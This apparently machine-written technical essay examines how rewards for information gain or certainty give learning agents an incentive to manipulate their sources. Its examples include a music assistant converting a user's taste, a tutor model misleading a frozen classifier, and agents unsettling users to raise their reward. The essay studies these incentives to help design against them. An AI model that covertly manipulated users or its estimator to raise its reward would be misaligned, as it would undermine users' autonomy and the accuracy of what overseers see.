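# When rewarding information gain gives agents an incentive to manipulate their information sources

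## Rewards for learning and the sources an agent learns from

Designers reward some artificial agents for learning because they want them to explore unfamiliar surroundings, choose informative experiments or find out what a user wants. The reward grows as the agent becomes less uncertain about something. But an agent can become less uncertain about a thing either by learning about it or by changing it so that there is little left to learn.

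Suppose a music assistant earns reward for becoming certain whether its user prefers jazz or folk. It can ask the user, who answers "jazz". Or it can play jazz every evening, praise the user's taste in it and stop mentioning folk, until after a month the user really does prefer jazz. Either way the assistant ends up certain and correct, so it earns the same reward. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision* that a person may have no fixed preference between two options, in which case further questions never yield a steadier prediction. They would have a home assistant notice this and stop asking, or rotate among the acceptable options. An assistant rewarded for certainty has a reason to keep trying, and with such a user persuasion may be the only method that works.

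Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a real system similar to the music assistant. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, they trained a language model to teach simulated students, and based part of its reward at each turn on how well a second model could guess the student's preferred learning style.

### Belief, entropy and information

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward, a number it receives after its actions. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The hidden state is the part of the situation that affects the outcome but that the agent cannot observe. For the teaching model, which can observe the conversation, the hidden state is the student's type.

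The agent cannot observe the hidden state, so it has a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the state might be. In theory it revises this belief by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of each user type proportional to the old probability times the chance that a user of that type would give the observed reply. Suppose the agent starts out thinking a user is equally likely to be a jazz lover or a folk lover. If jazz lovers pick a jazz record 80% of the time and folk lovers pick one 40% of the time, one jazz pick raises the probability that the user is a jazz lover from one half to two thirds.

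Wan and colleagues assume that the user's type stays fixed for the whole conversation. This is convenient, but it hides the problem of manipulation because the model leaves out the possibility that an agent could talk a user into a different type.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from information theory, and Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formulas. Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

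H(b) = −Σ b(x) log₂ b(x)

A belief split evenly between jazz and folk has an entropy of 1 bit. A 90:10 split has 0.47 bits, and certainty has 0. A belief spread evenly over ten genres has 3.32 bits.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a belief has moved:

D(new‖old) = Σ new(x) log₂ [new(x) / old(x)]

If the assistant's belief shifts from 90:10 for jazz to 90:10 for folk, it has moved by 2.54 bits, but its entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after.

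Mutual information measures how much an observation tells, on average, about the target, which is the thing the agent is trying to learn:

I(target; observation) = H(target) − H(target | observation)

The last term is the entropy that remains, on average, after the agent sees the observation. If the agent starts with a 50/50 belief about the user's taste, an answer that is right nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits of information about that taste, while an answer about the weather provides none.

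The fall in entropy and the KL divergence both equal the mutual information when averaged over all possible answers. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls this average the expected information gain. For a single answer, the fall in entropy and the KL divergence can differ widely, as the swing from jazz to folk shows. Once an agent can alter the target, it matters a good deal which of them the designer put into the reward.

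### Why designers reward learning

The oldest use of information gain as a reward is in choosing experiments. In 1956 Lindley published a measure of the information an experiment provides, for cases where the object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". By this measure, the best experiment is the one expected to lower the experimenter's entropy the most. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* expresses Lindley's suggestion as a utility equal to the negative entropy of the final belief, so the experimenter's score depends only on how sure he ends up. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley's rationale did not come from decision theory, and Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic one in 1979.

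Information gain is mostly harmless when statisticians use it to score experiments because, as Rainforth and colleagues mention in passing, the starting belief about the target usually does not depend on which experiment is chosen. For example, pointing a telescope at a star does not change the star. But an assistant puts its questions to a person, and the questions can change that person's mind.

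Designers also reward learning to encourage exploration. In many tasks the ordinary reward is rare, and an agent in a maze may wander for a very long time before it receives any. Wan and colleagues cite two well-known remedies. Houthooft and colleagues (2016) rewarded an agent for reducing the uncertainty in its model of how the environment responds, and Pathak and colleagues (2017) rewarded it for reaching outcomes that it could not yet predict. These rewards differ in how they treat unpredictability. Belikov splits the unpredictability of an observation into a part that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world, and a part that comes from not knowing it. Prediction error includes both parts, while information gain includes only the second, so a screen full of static can keep producing prediction errors while yielding almost no information.

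Users are also a source, and they tend to leave out part of what they want. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to interrupt a tool-using agent and ask the user clarifying questions. The model is rewarded for how much a question and its answer raise the log-probability it gives to the user's true goal, which the trainers know. Across five agents on simulated retail and airline tasks, the clarifier raised the success rate by 3.7% over no clarification and added only 0.3 steps to the average interaction, so designers have good reasons to keep using the method.

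### Target, channel and estimator

The assistant might influence its reward by acting on any of three things. The target is the user's taste. The channel is the set of questions, answers and logged track skips through which evidence about that taste arrives. The estimator is the calculation that turns this evidence into a belief.

The month of saxophones changed the target the assistant was learning about. The assistant's resulting belief is both confident and correct, so testing the belief's accuracy will not reveal this change.

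Work on the channel is often just good practice, like cleaning a lens. In the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. They note that he might value control over the weather forecast because he would like to make it more accurate. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), gives a similar case involving a step count. The agent gains nothing by fixing the count at any one number, but control over it can still be valuable because the agent can use that control to get better information.

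The same access lets an agent corrupt the answers it receives. An assistant that asks "You love jazz, don't you?" will get a lot of yeses. An estimator that accounts for how people answer leading questions would give those yeses little weight, so corrupted answers make the assistant more certain only if the estimator fails to account for the corruption. A source can also be flawed from the start. Deng and colleagues warn that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the clarifier earns its reward without learning to ask good questions. They instead used a simulated user that gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

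The estimator is the easiest of the three to overlook. Deng and colleagues let the same model ask the questions and score the belief, arguing that the reward should reflect what the policy itself has learned. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead scores each question with a frozen predictor, which training never updates, so that the reward does not shift as the policy changes. But the agent can still learn what misleads a frozen estimator. The classifier that Wan and colleagues used was also frozen, and under a reward for low entropy the teacher insisted on hands-on activities with a student who had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues read this as an attempt to convince the classifier. In this case the belief is confident but wrong, and a trainer who knows the right answer can catch the error.

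### Information as a means and as an end

Mr Jones is also an example of someone who wants information for the sake of something else. Everitt, Fox and colleagues measure the value of an observation to him by comparing how well he can expect to do with and without it. The forecast has value because it changes how much he waters, while knowing whether the newspaper has arrived has none. An agent rewarded for being certain whether the newspaper has arrived would check the doormat anyway.

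In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared seeking information for its own sake with seeking it to do a task better. Their assistant, REVOIR, simulates the possible answers to a question and estimates how good its eventual response would be after each. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of responding at once. They then replaced the task reward with the logarithm of the probability that the assistant's belief assigns to an intent. The expected reward becomes the negative entropy of the belief, and when questions carry no penalty and acting reveals nothing, the advantage of asking over acting is exactly the expected information gain. Mathematically, seeking information for its own sake is therefore a special case of seeking it for a task, where the whole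 task is to know the intent.

The two versions then answered ambiguous questions for simulated users, with Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model. When the conversation ended at the assistant's answer, REVOIR reached a correctness score of 0.55 out of 1 with 5.6 questions. The uncertainty-reducer asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. When users could correct a bad answer, the uncertainty-reducer's best score was slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections against REVOIR's 3.6. Score differences of a hundredth are too small to mean much. The extra questions are the more solid finding, and they arise because the uncertainty-reducer keeps asking until it is sure, while REVOIR stops when further answers would no longer improve its response.

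In the jazz case, an assistant that values information only as a means to an end gains nothing by settling which genre the user prefers if the user is equally happy with both. It may still have other reasons to change the user's tastes, since a listener with simple tastes is easier to please.

### Incentives and behaviour

An agent has a control incentive over a variable when it can raise its reward by changing that variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines this precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and which mark the agent's decision and its reward. The definition uses two hypothetical copies of the decision. One can affect the world only through the variable, and the other affects the world in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to the reward, the agent has a control incentive over the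 variable. This can happen only if the graph has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the reward.

Mr Jones would value control over the weather, but his sprinkler does not affect it, so he has a control incentive over the grass but not over the weather. For the music assistant, the path runs from what it plays to what the user likes, then to the belief, and then to the reward. If the first arrow were removed, as in the telescope example, the assistant would have no control incentive over the user's taste. However, the graph shows only whether an incentive exists, not how strong it is.

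An agent that has an incentive to manipulate may still not do so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why a system may never act on an incentive: too little data or training, too little capacity, or a policy stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward even though a more distant policy would earn more. The agent's horizon also matters. Acquiring a taste for jazz takes a person more than one turn, so an agent that optimises one turn at a time has little to gain from trying to instil it.

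Manipulative behavior also doesn't show that an agent's reward encouraged it, because a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text, without any reward for them. A proof about a reward formula and a transcript of a chatbot browbeating a student are therefore different kinds of evidence, and neither can replace the other.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes rather than offering a single definition: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it does so with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it is harmful. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, a definition that doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind.

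Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. Carroll and colleagues call a system's influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent, and coercion if they know about it but do not assent. Coercion typically works by leaving people only one acceptable choice. Manipulation need not give anyone a false belief (everything the user comes to believe about Coltrane may be true), so they treat deception as a special case of it.

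Intent and harm are harder criteria to apply. There is no agreed test for intent in a machine, and judging harm requires deciding what the user would have come to like without the assistant and whether that would have been better. Some researchers avoid judging harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn more, because the program's whole purpose is to change what students believe.

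A workable definition is that an agent rewarded for learning manipulates a person when it systematically changes that person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour in a way that raises its own reward, without the person being aware of it. The word "systematically" excludes accidents, such as an exploring policy that uses a covert trick once by chance. Carroll and colleagues give such accidents as the main worry about leaving intent out of the definition. The definition still includes some influence that is harmless or even beneficial.

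By this standard, the month of saxophones is manipulation. If the assistant had told its user that it was trying to win them over to jazz, and the user had agreed, it would have been persuasion, even though the control incentive would have been the same. When the source is a room or a data stream, there is nobody to hide anything from, so "manipulate" has only its older sense of handling, meaning that the agent alters the source and its reward goes up.

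## What the reward formula pays for: learning a fact or changing it

When an agent can change its target, its belief shifts twice in every step, first when it acts, because it expects the action to affect the target, and again when it observes the result. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, give each shift its own equation. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden.) A prediction step turns the current belief into the one the agent holds after acting but before observing. An update step then applies Bayes' rule to the observation.

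Lauri and colleagues define information gain as the uncertainty of the predicted belief minus the expected uncertainty after the observation. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, moving the terms around gives this identity:

H(target | observation, action) = H(target | action) − I(target; observation | action)

In words, the entropy the agent can expect to end up with equals the entropy its action leaves, minus the information it then gains.

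If no action can affect the target, the first term on the right is the entropy the agent started with. Only the second term can change, so the agent has to learn something to become more certain. The astronomer is in this position with the star. If actions can affect the target, the agent can also lower the first term by pushing the target towards one value, without observing anything.

### Acting blind

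Physicists have studied the same two terms in machines. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that a controller can remove at most as much entropy from a system as it could without observing the system, plus the information it gathers about it. Each bit the controller learns therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy.

Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares blind control to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. A driver who pulls it for long enough knows the car's speed without looking at the speedometer. Blind control lowers entropy when it is many-to-one, that is, when it maps several starting states to fewer final states. Turning both jazz lovers and folk lovers into jazz lovers is an example. An action that only swaps states doesn't lower entropy by itself,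 so a device that can only flip a bit or leave it alone must measure an evenly mixed bit before it can reduce the bit's entropy.

The entropy here belongs to the system, whereas the rewards in question depend on an agent's belief. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a measurement lowers the entropy only for an observer who has the reading, while acting on the system lowers it for everyone. If a user tells the assistant that she likes jazz, only the assistant is better informed, but if the assistant has spent a month getting its users to like jazz, anyone who knows about the campaign can guess their taste.

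Lauri and colleagues chose to reward low uncertainty rather than information gain. They imagine a robot that can move fast and lose track of its position by a lot, or move slowly and lose track by a little. Its sensor then provides k bits either way. A reward for low uncertainty favours the slow move. They write that information gain favours the fast one, but by their own definition both moves gain exactly k bits. A robotics engineer still has good reason to avoid rewarding information gain, since it doesn't penalise the robot for losing track of its position. But the reward they recommend instead is the one that rewards an agent for forcing its target into a known state.

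### A user who likes A or B

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. The results are calculated from the formulas.

A user is equally likely to prefer A or B, so the assistant starts with 1 bit of entropy about the preference. If the assistant asks, the user answers correctly 80% of the time. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives a convenient formula for the information gain from a question, which is the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the preference were known. The answer is equally likely to be A or B, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the preference were known, the answer would have an 80:20 split, with an entropy of 0.722 bits. Asking the question therefore gains 0.278 bits and leaves 0.722 bits of entropy about the preference.

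Suppose the assistant instead runs a campaign that turns 90% of B-users into A-users and leaves A-users unchanged. The user now has a 95% chance of liking A, and the entropy is 0.286 bits, although the assistant has asked nothing. If it asks afterwards, it will hear "A" 77% of the time. Because the answer is so predictable, asking gains only 0.056 bits and leaves 0.230 bits of entropy.

| Plan | Entropy left | Entropy drop | Information gain | Information about the original preference |
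|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Convert | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0 | 0 |
| Convert, then ask | 0.230 | 0.770 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| Ask, then convert to the answer given | 0.141 | 0.859 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

An agent rewarded for certainty or for a drop in entropy gets more reward by converting than by asking. With an information-gain reward, it gets more from asking the honest question than from either plan that starts with a conversion.

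How strongly a certainty reward favours conversion depends on how persuasive the assistant is. If the campaign wins over 90% of B-users, it reduces uncertainty more than four honest questions would, but slightly less than five. Four questions would leave 0.309 bits and five would leave 0.236, if the user's mistakes were independent. But 90% is a generous assumption. If the campaign won over only 60% of B-users, it would leave an 80:20 split, the same as after one honest question. Below 60%, a single question would leave less uncertainty than the campaign. An agent that is not very persuasive and can ask questions easily may therefore ask users what they prefer under a certainty reward, then switch to converting them as it gets more persuasive.

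The last column scores the assistant on how much it learns about what the user liked before the assistant acted. Asking immediately provides 0.278 bits. Converting the user to A and then asking provides only about 0.004 bits, because the answer now barely depends on the user's original taste. After the conversion attempt, users who originally liked A say "A" 80% of the time, and users who originally liked B say "A" 74% of the time.

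In the bottom row, the assistant asks first, then campaigns for whatever the user said. This plan leaves the least entropy of the four, and it changes the tastes of only 18% of users, against 45% for a campaign that always favours A. Those 18% misspoke, and the assistant then persuaded them to prefer the option they had named by mistake. A score based on the original preference does not penalise this, because the assistant gained its 0.278 bits before the campaign started. An information-gain reward does not penalise it either, and neither formula rewards it.

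Designers can also go wrong in how they calculate information gain. Wan and colleagues define one of their six rewards for the teaching model as the KL divergence between the belief after a turn and the belief before it. This is correct under their assumption that the student's type never changes. But if the belief tracks a user who can change, the formula also counts changes the assistant causes. If the assistant's influence moves the belief from 50:50 to 95:5, the formula records 0.714 bits of information gain, although the assistant has learned nothing about the user.

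To reward only learning, the designer has to compare the final belief with the predicted belief, which already accounts for the action's effects. This requires a model of how each remark shifts a person's taste, which is much harder to build than a list of user types.

### Pressing and unsettling the user

Information gain comes out of the example looking fairly respectable. Two variations make it look worse.

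In one, the user's taste stays fixed but the assistant can improve the answers. It repeats the question, refuses to move on or goes through the user's purchase history until the answers are 99% reliable, which raises the gain from 0.278 bits to 0.919. Every column of the table would reward this, including the last one, because the assistant is finding out what the user originally liked. The objection is that people dislike interrogation, which a formula that counts only bits doesn't measure.

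In the other variation, the assistant is already 90% sure that its user likes A, so even a perfect answer could provide only 0.469 bits. Suppose the assistant first tries to persuade the user to prefer B, which works on four in nine users who like A. The odds are now even, and a perfect answer about the user's current preference provides a full bit. The assistant has more than doubled its reward by making the user's preference less predictable, but the same answer now provides only 0.108 bits about the original preference, instead of 0.469.

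An information-gain reward can therefore encourage an agent to make a target less certain, just as a certainty reward encourages it to make the target more certain. The robot in Lauri and colleagues' example gained k bits either way only because they fixed the sensor's contribution in advance. With many real sensors, a robot that is less certain of its position learns more from the same reading. An agent that can keep re-randomising its target can also collect the reward repeatedly, which underlies several failures in curiosity-driven agents.

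### Why Bayes' rule does not protect the target

An assistant that plans to become convinced of A seems to break a rule of probability theory, because a Bayesian cannot expect evidence to push a belief in a particular direction. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the user likes A, the beliefs it might hold after the answer must average out to 50%. They do here, since an answer of "A" would raise the belief to 80%, an answer of "B" would lower it to 20%, and the two answers are equally likely.

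The rule is correct, but it applies only to the update step. In Lauri and colleagues' equation for that step, Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation. Averaging over observations multiplies each resulting belief by that same probability, so the two cancel and leave the predicted belief, which the agent held after acting but before observing. This average equals the belief the agent held before acting only if the action left the target unchanged.

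In the example, the campaign moves the belief from 50% to 95% before the assistant asks anything. If the assistant then asks, it hears "A" 77% of the time and its belief rises to 98.7%, or it hears "B" 23% of the time and its belief falls to 82.6%. These average to 95%, as the rule requires. The jump from 50% to 95% happened in the prediction step, which the rule does not constrain. Researchers on value learning call a learning process riggable when an agent can shift the average of what it will learn by choosing how to act.

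The rule provides protection when the target is fixed and the estimator is correct, because the prediction step then changes nothing. Users' tastes can change, so the target is no longer fixed, which is easy to overlook when applying the rule to them.

### Paying for the drop

One obvious fix is to reward reductions in entropy rather than low entropy itself. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation*, did this with a simulated robot arm that opens doors and drawers. Some of the objects look like drawers but swing on a hinge, so the robot has to pull and watch what moves. It starts with 200 guesses about the joint and reweights them after each movement. Besides its reward for opening the object, it gets a reward equal to the entropy of its belief before each movement minus the entropy afterwards.

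Liu and colleagues rewarded drops in entropy rather than low entropy itself, because a robot that had already worked out the joint could keep collecting a low-entropy reward while standing still. Each drop is rewarded only once. Wan and colleagues saw a similar problem in language models, which dragged out their conversations when rewarded for accuracy at every turn. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

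The complete method opened 61.7% of a set of deceptive objects, against 44.4% for the best earlier method. It also included a new way of feeding the belief into the robot's policy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

The drops add up in a simple way. Writing H₀ for the entropy at the start and H_T for the entropy after T steps:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

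Every middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, meaning these terms cancel. The agent's total reward is therefore the initial entropy minus the final entropy, whatever it does along the way.

This removes the gain from stalling. It also removes the gain from repeatedly unsettling and resettling a target, since each rise in entropy subtracts as much reward as the next fall adds. It does not remove the gain from conversion. In the A/B example, the assistant earns 0.714 bits for the campaign and 0.056 for the question, a total of 0.770, and the formula counts both the same way. The robot arm has no such option because persuasion cannot change a hinge into a slide.

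The cancellation is also easy to break by changing the reward per bit over time. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for a spaceship game whose hidden rules stay the same for five matches. The agent is rewarded for drops in entropy about those rules, but the reward per bit shrinks from match to match so that the agent explores early. This is sensible in their game. But if the agent could change the target, it could gain reward by making the target predictable in the first match, when the reward per bit is high, and letting it become uncertain again in the last, when the penalty is small.

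### The shaping theorem and the last step

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied when a designer can add extra reward as a hint without changing which behaviour is best. Their general theorem, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, covers rewards built from differences. Such a hint went wrong in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, they report in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

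The solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay

F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies future reward for each step of delay. The theorem is that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the bicycle example, the potential might rise as the bicycle nears the goal, so that riding a metre away would lose the reward gained by riding a metre towards it.

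The proof uses the telescoping sum again, with discounting. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the extra reward over T steps adds up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, so in a task that never ends only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every policy. The theorem also has a converse. Among extra rewards that depend only on the transition from one state to the next, only this form is safe whatever the task and its dynamics, apart from rescaling the whole reward.

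In 2013 Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, extended the method to agents that hold beliefs about a hidden state. They made the potential a function of the belief and suggested the agent's certainty as one option. If Φ is minus the entropy, F becomes an entropy drop that includes a discount factor. Wan and colleagues cite this version of the theorem to support their own rewards. They conclude that adding a reward for knowing the user does not change the best policy and may make it easier to find.

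If that held for real conversations, the conversion problem would largely disappear. The telescoping sum is the same whether the entropy fell through a question or through a campaign, so neither could change what is optimal. But conversations end, and *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the extra reward can change what is optimal when episodes end. After N steps the extra reward still includes γᴺΦ(last state), and the agent's actions help decide which state is last. In the paper's example, an agent can finish in one place for a reward of 100 or in another for nothing. If the designer gives the worthless finish a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, the agent prefers the worthless finish for any γ above 10/99.

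This term shrinks as the task gets longer. With γ at 0.99, 90% of it remains after a ten-step conversation, but it is negligible after a thousand steps. For an assistant with an entropy potential, the term is a bonus for being certain when the conversation ends, and a successful campaign earns that bonus just as a good question does. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) identifies the same problem for curiosity-type rewards.

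Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this works because shaping adds potential at one step and subtracts it at the next, so any potential left at the end of an episode is never subtracted. In a one-turn version of the A/B conversation, the reward from the ordinary entropy drop is 0.278 bits for asking and 0.714 bits for converting. With the final potential set to zero, the reward is 1 bit for either. The rewards that Wan and colleagues list include no such correction, so by this argument they add an incentive to leave the classifier confident at the end.

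The discount factor can cause a similar leak. Wan and colleagues include γ in their theorem but omit it from the entropy differences they list, and the robot's reward omits it too. This makes no difference when γ is 1. When γ is 0.99, the plain difference H_t − H_{t+1} equals the theorem's version minus one hundredth of H_{t+1}, so the agent also receives a small certainty reward at every step. If the entropy stays constant over an endless task, the discounted sum of those hundredths equals that entropy.

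Sometimes the designer wants the leftover term. Eck and colleagues tested their method on a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. It moves around a grid of rocks, where sampling a good rock earns 10 points, sampling a bad one loses 10 and leaving the grid earns 10. Without shaping, the planner tended to take the certain 10 points for leaving. With a potential that favoured being sure about the rocks before leaving, it stayed and scored much higher. Grześ points out that shaping needs a non-zero final potential in this kind of planning. The bonus for final certainty draws the short-sighted planner towards the rocks, and observing a rock doesn't change its quality.

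With the correction in place, the entropy reward adds no incentive to convert users or to question them. It can only help training find a policy that the task reward already favoured. A designer who wants the agent to ask more questions than the task reward would justify needs an entropy reward that changes which policy is optimal, and then the theorem offers no protection. The theorem also doesn't remove the task reward's own incentives, including any incentive to simplify a user's tastes.

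### The path from action to reward

The arithmetic above requires numbers that designers rarely have, such as how many users a campaign would convert, but the path test for a control incentive requires only the arrows of a causal influence diagram. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a single decision, a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable if and only if it has a path from the decision through that variable to the reward.

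When the assistant asks questions, the path also runs through the user's answer:

action → user's taste → user's answer → belief → reward

Removing the first arrow removes only the control incentive over the taste. The assistant can still have a control incentive over the answer, because its questions affect what the user says. This is why the interrogation in the earlier example earned such a high reward even though the taste was fixed.

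In this theorem, "allows" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce an incentive, though different numbers might not. The diagram has the same path under a certainty reward, an entropy-drop reward and an information-gain reward, so it cannot show that one of them favours settling the user and another may favour unsettling them.

A control incentive can be an incentive to leave a variable alone. Under the formal definition, an agent has a control incentive over a variable when its expected reward would rise or fall if the variable responded as though the agent had chosen some other action. An assistant scored on the user's original preference has a control incentive over the user's current taste, because disturbing the taste before asking would ruin the answer. It therefore has an incentive to leave the taste alone, at least until it has asked.

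The criterion covers only one decision, so it doesn't directly apply to a conversation, which involves many. Everitt and colleagues suggest either holding all but one of the decisions fixed or treating the entire policy as a single decision. The second option works for one assistant with one user, but it no longer shows which remark in the conversation the incentive applies to.

The assistant's action can also change its belief directly, regardless of the user's real taste. When the assistant tries to convert the user without asking what they like, its entropy falls because its own model predicts that the campaign worked. An assistant whose model overestimates how persuasive it is would therefore receive reward for conversions that never happened. Asking the user afterwards is only a weak check, since an answer of "B" still leaves the assistant 83% sure that the user likes A.

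## Agents that make their surroundings predictable

An agent rewarded for certainty can learn about its target, change the target, or simply go somewhere nothing happens. This last possibility is called the dark-room problem, which arose as an objection to a theory of the brain.

Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things persist by keeping their surprise low. Surprise means −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the organism's model assigns to what it senses. A sensation with a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits of surprise, and average surprise is entropy. Critics asked why, if so, animals don't find a dark, quiet corner and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated the objection and concluded that "there's more to life than that", as quoted in a review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

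*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the dark-room problem as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. The sensations in a dark room have low entropy H(s), but the free-energy principle concerns H(s | m), the average surprise under the model m that the organism embodies. For example, someone who turns up for a football match and finds the ground empty receives uneventful sensations but is still surprised. Animals that evolved to expect rich surroundings would likewise find a dark room surprising and leave, while cave-dwelling species stay because they evolved to expect the dark.

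Thornton objects that this leaves open where the model comes from. He imagines four robots that film football matches and minimise surprise, each with its own way of calculating probabilities. When a blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. A third expects fine texture and ends up in a back room, looking at a tartan flag. The fourth has a realistic model of the world, works out that a pink elephant is standing on the pitch, and flees.

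Friston answers that selection, whether by evolution or by a robot designer, would favour the model with the lowest average surprise. That is reasonable for animals, but an engineer who writes a reward for low surprise has no evolutionary history to rely on and has to decide what the agent will treat as probable. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) likewise point out that Friston's reply relies on built-in expectations, which a reward without preferences lacks.

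### Rewarding familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise with no other reward. During each episode the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has visited so far, and its reward for reaching a new state is the log-probability of that state:

r = log p(new state)

Suppose the agent has spent nine steps in the kitchen and one in the garden. Another step in the kitchen earns log₂ 0.9, or −0.15 bits, while a step in the garden earns −3.32 bits. Each step in the kitchen also makes the kitchen more familiar, so habits reinforce themselves. The policy receives the current distribution as an input, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change what is familiar later.

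Berseth and colleagues intended the method for what they call unstable environments, where disruptive things happen whether or not the agent acts, such as Tetris, where blocks keep falling. In Tetris the agent learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. In the shooting game Doom it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, while agents rewarded for novelty jumped off.

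The method can still lead an agent to explore. In a maze where enemies chased the agent, the best policies were to search for the doors to a safe room, which meant more surprise early on but much less later. The agent learned these policies only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static world the agent may find a trivial way to keep entropy low. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) presents two small worlds that show both outcomes. In one, butterflies move at random, and the surprise-minimising agent catches them because a free butterfly keeps producing new configurations. The other is a motionless maze with an exit, and the agent stands still there.

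The butterfly result looks weaker in a later test. Furutanpey and Dustdar reran the surprise minimiser in 15 training runs, each with a different random starting point. It caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, against 2.29 for an agent moving at random and 4.11 for one trained to catch them. They used the method's published settings without tuning them for this world, which may have lowered its score. The maze result held up. At its best, the surprise minimiser reached the exit in about 1% of episodes, while two curiosity methods reached it every time.

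Hugessen and colleagues' solution was an agent that chooses in each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It learns which to choose from a score that compares the entropy it ends up with to the entropy a random agent would produce. A large difference in either direction earns a high score. The score therefore directly rewards control over how predictable the surroundings are, as they intended.

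### Beliefs about things out of sight

If a surprise minimiser has a limited view, it can look away from the butterflies instead of dealing with them. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to prevent this by scoring the agent's beliefs about the world, including the parts it can't currently see. In their example, the agent becomes less sure where a goat is when the goat wanders out of view. An agent rewarded for staying sure therefore has a reason to find the goat and then build a fence around it.

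The agent sees only images, so it has to learn what to form beliefs about. Its belief model consists of neural networks trained together. One predicts a hidden code for the next moment from the current code and the agent's action. Another corrects this prediction using the new image. A third reconstructs the image from the code, so training favors codes that represent whatever affects what the agent sees. The first two networks perform the prediction and update steps described in the previous section. The code has 16 variables with 16 possible values each, so complete uncertainty about it would be 64 bits.

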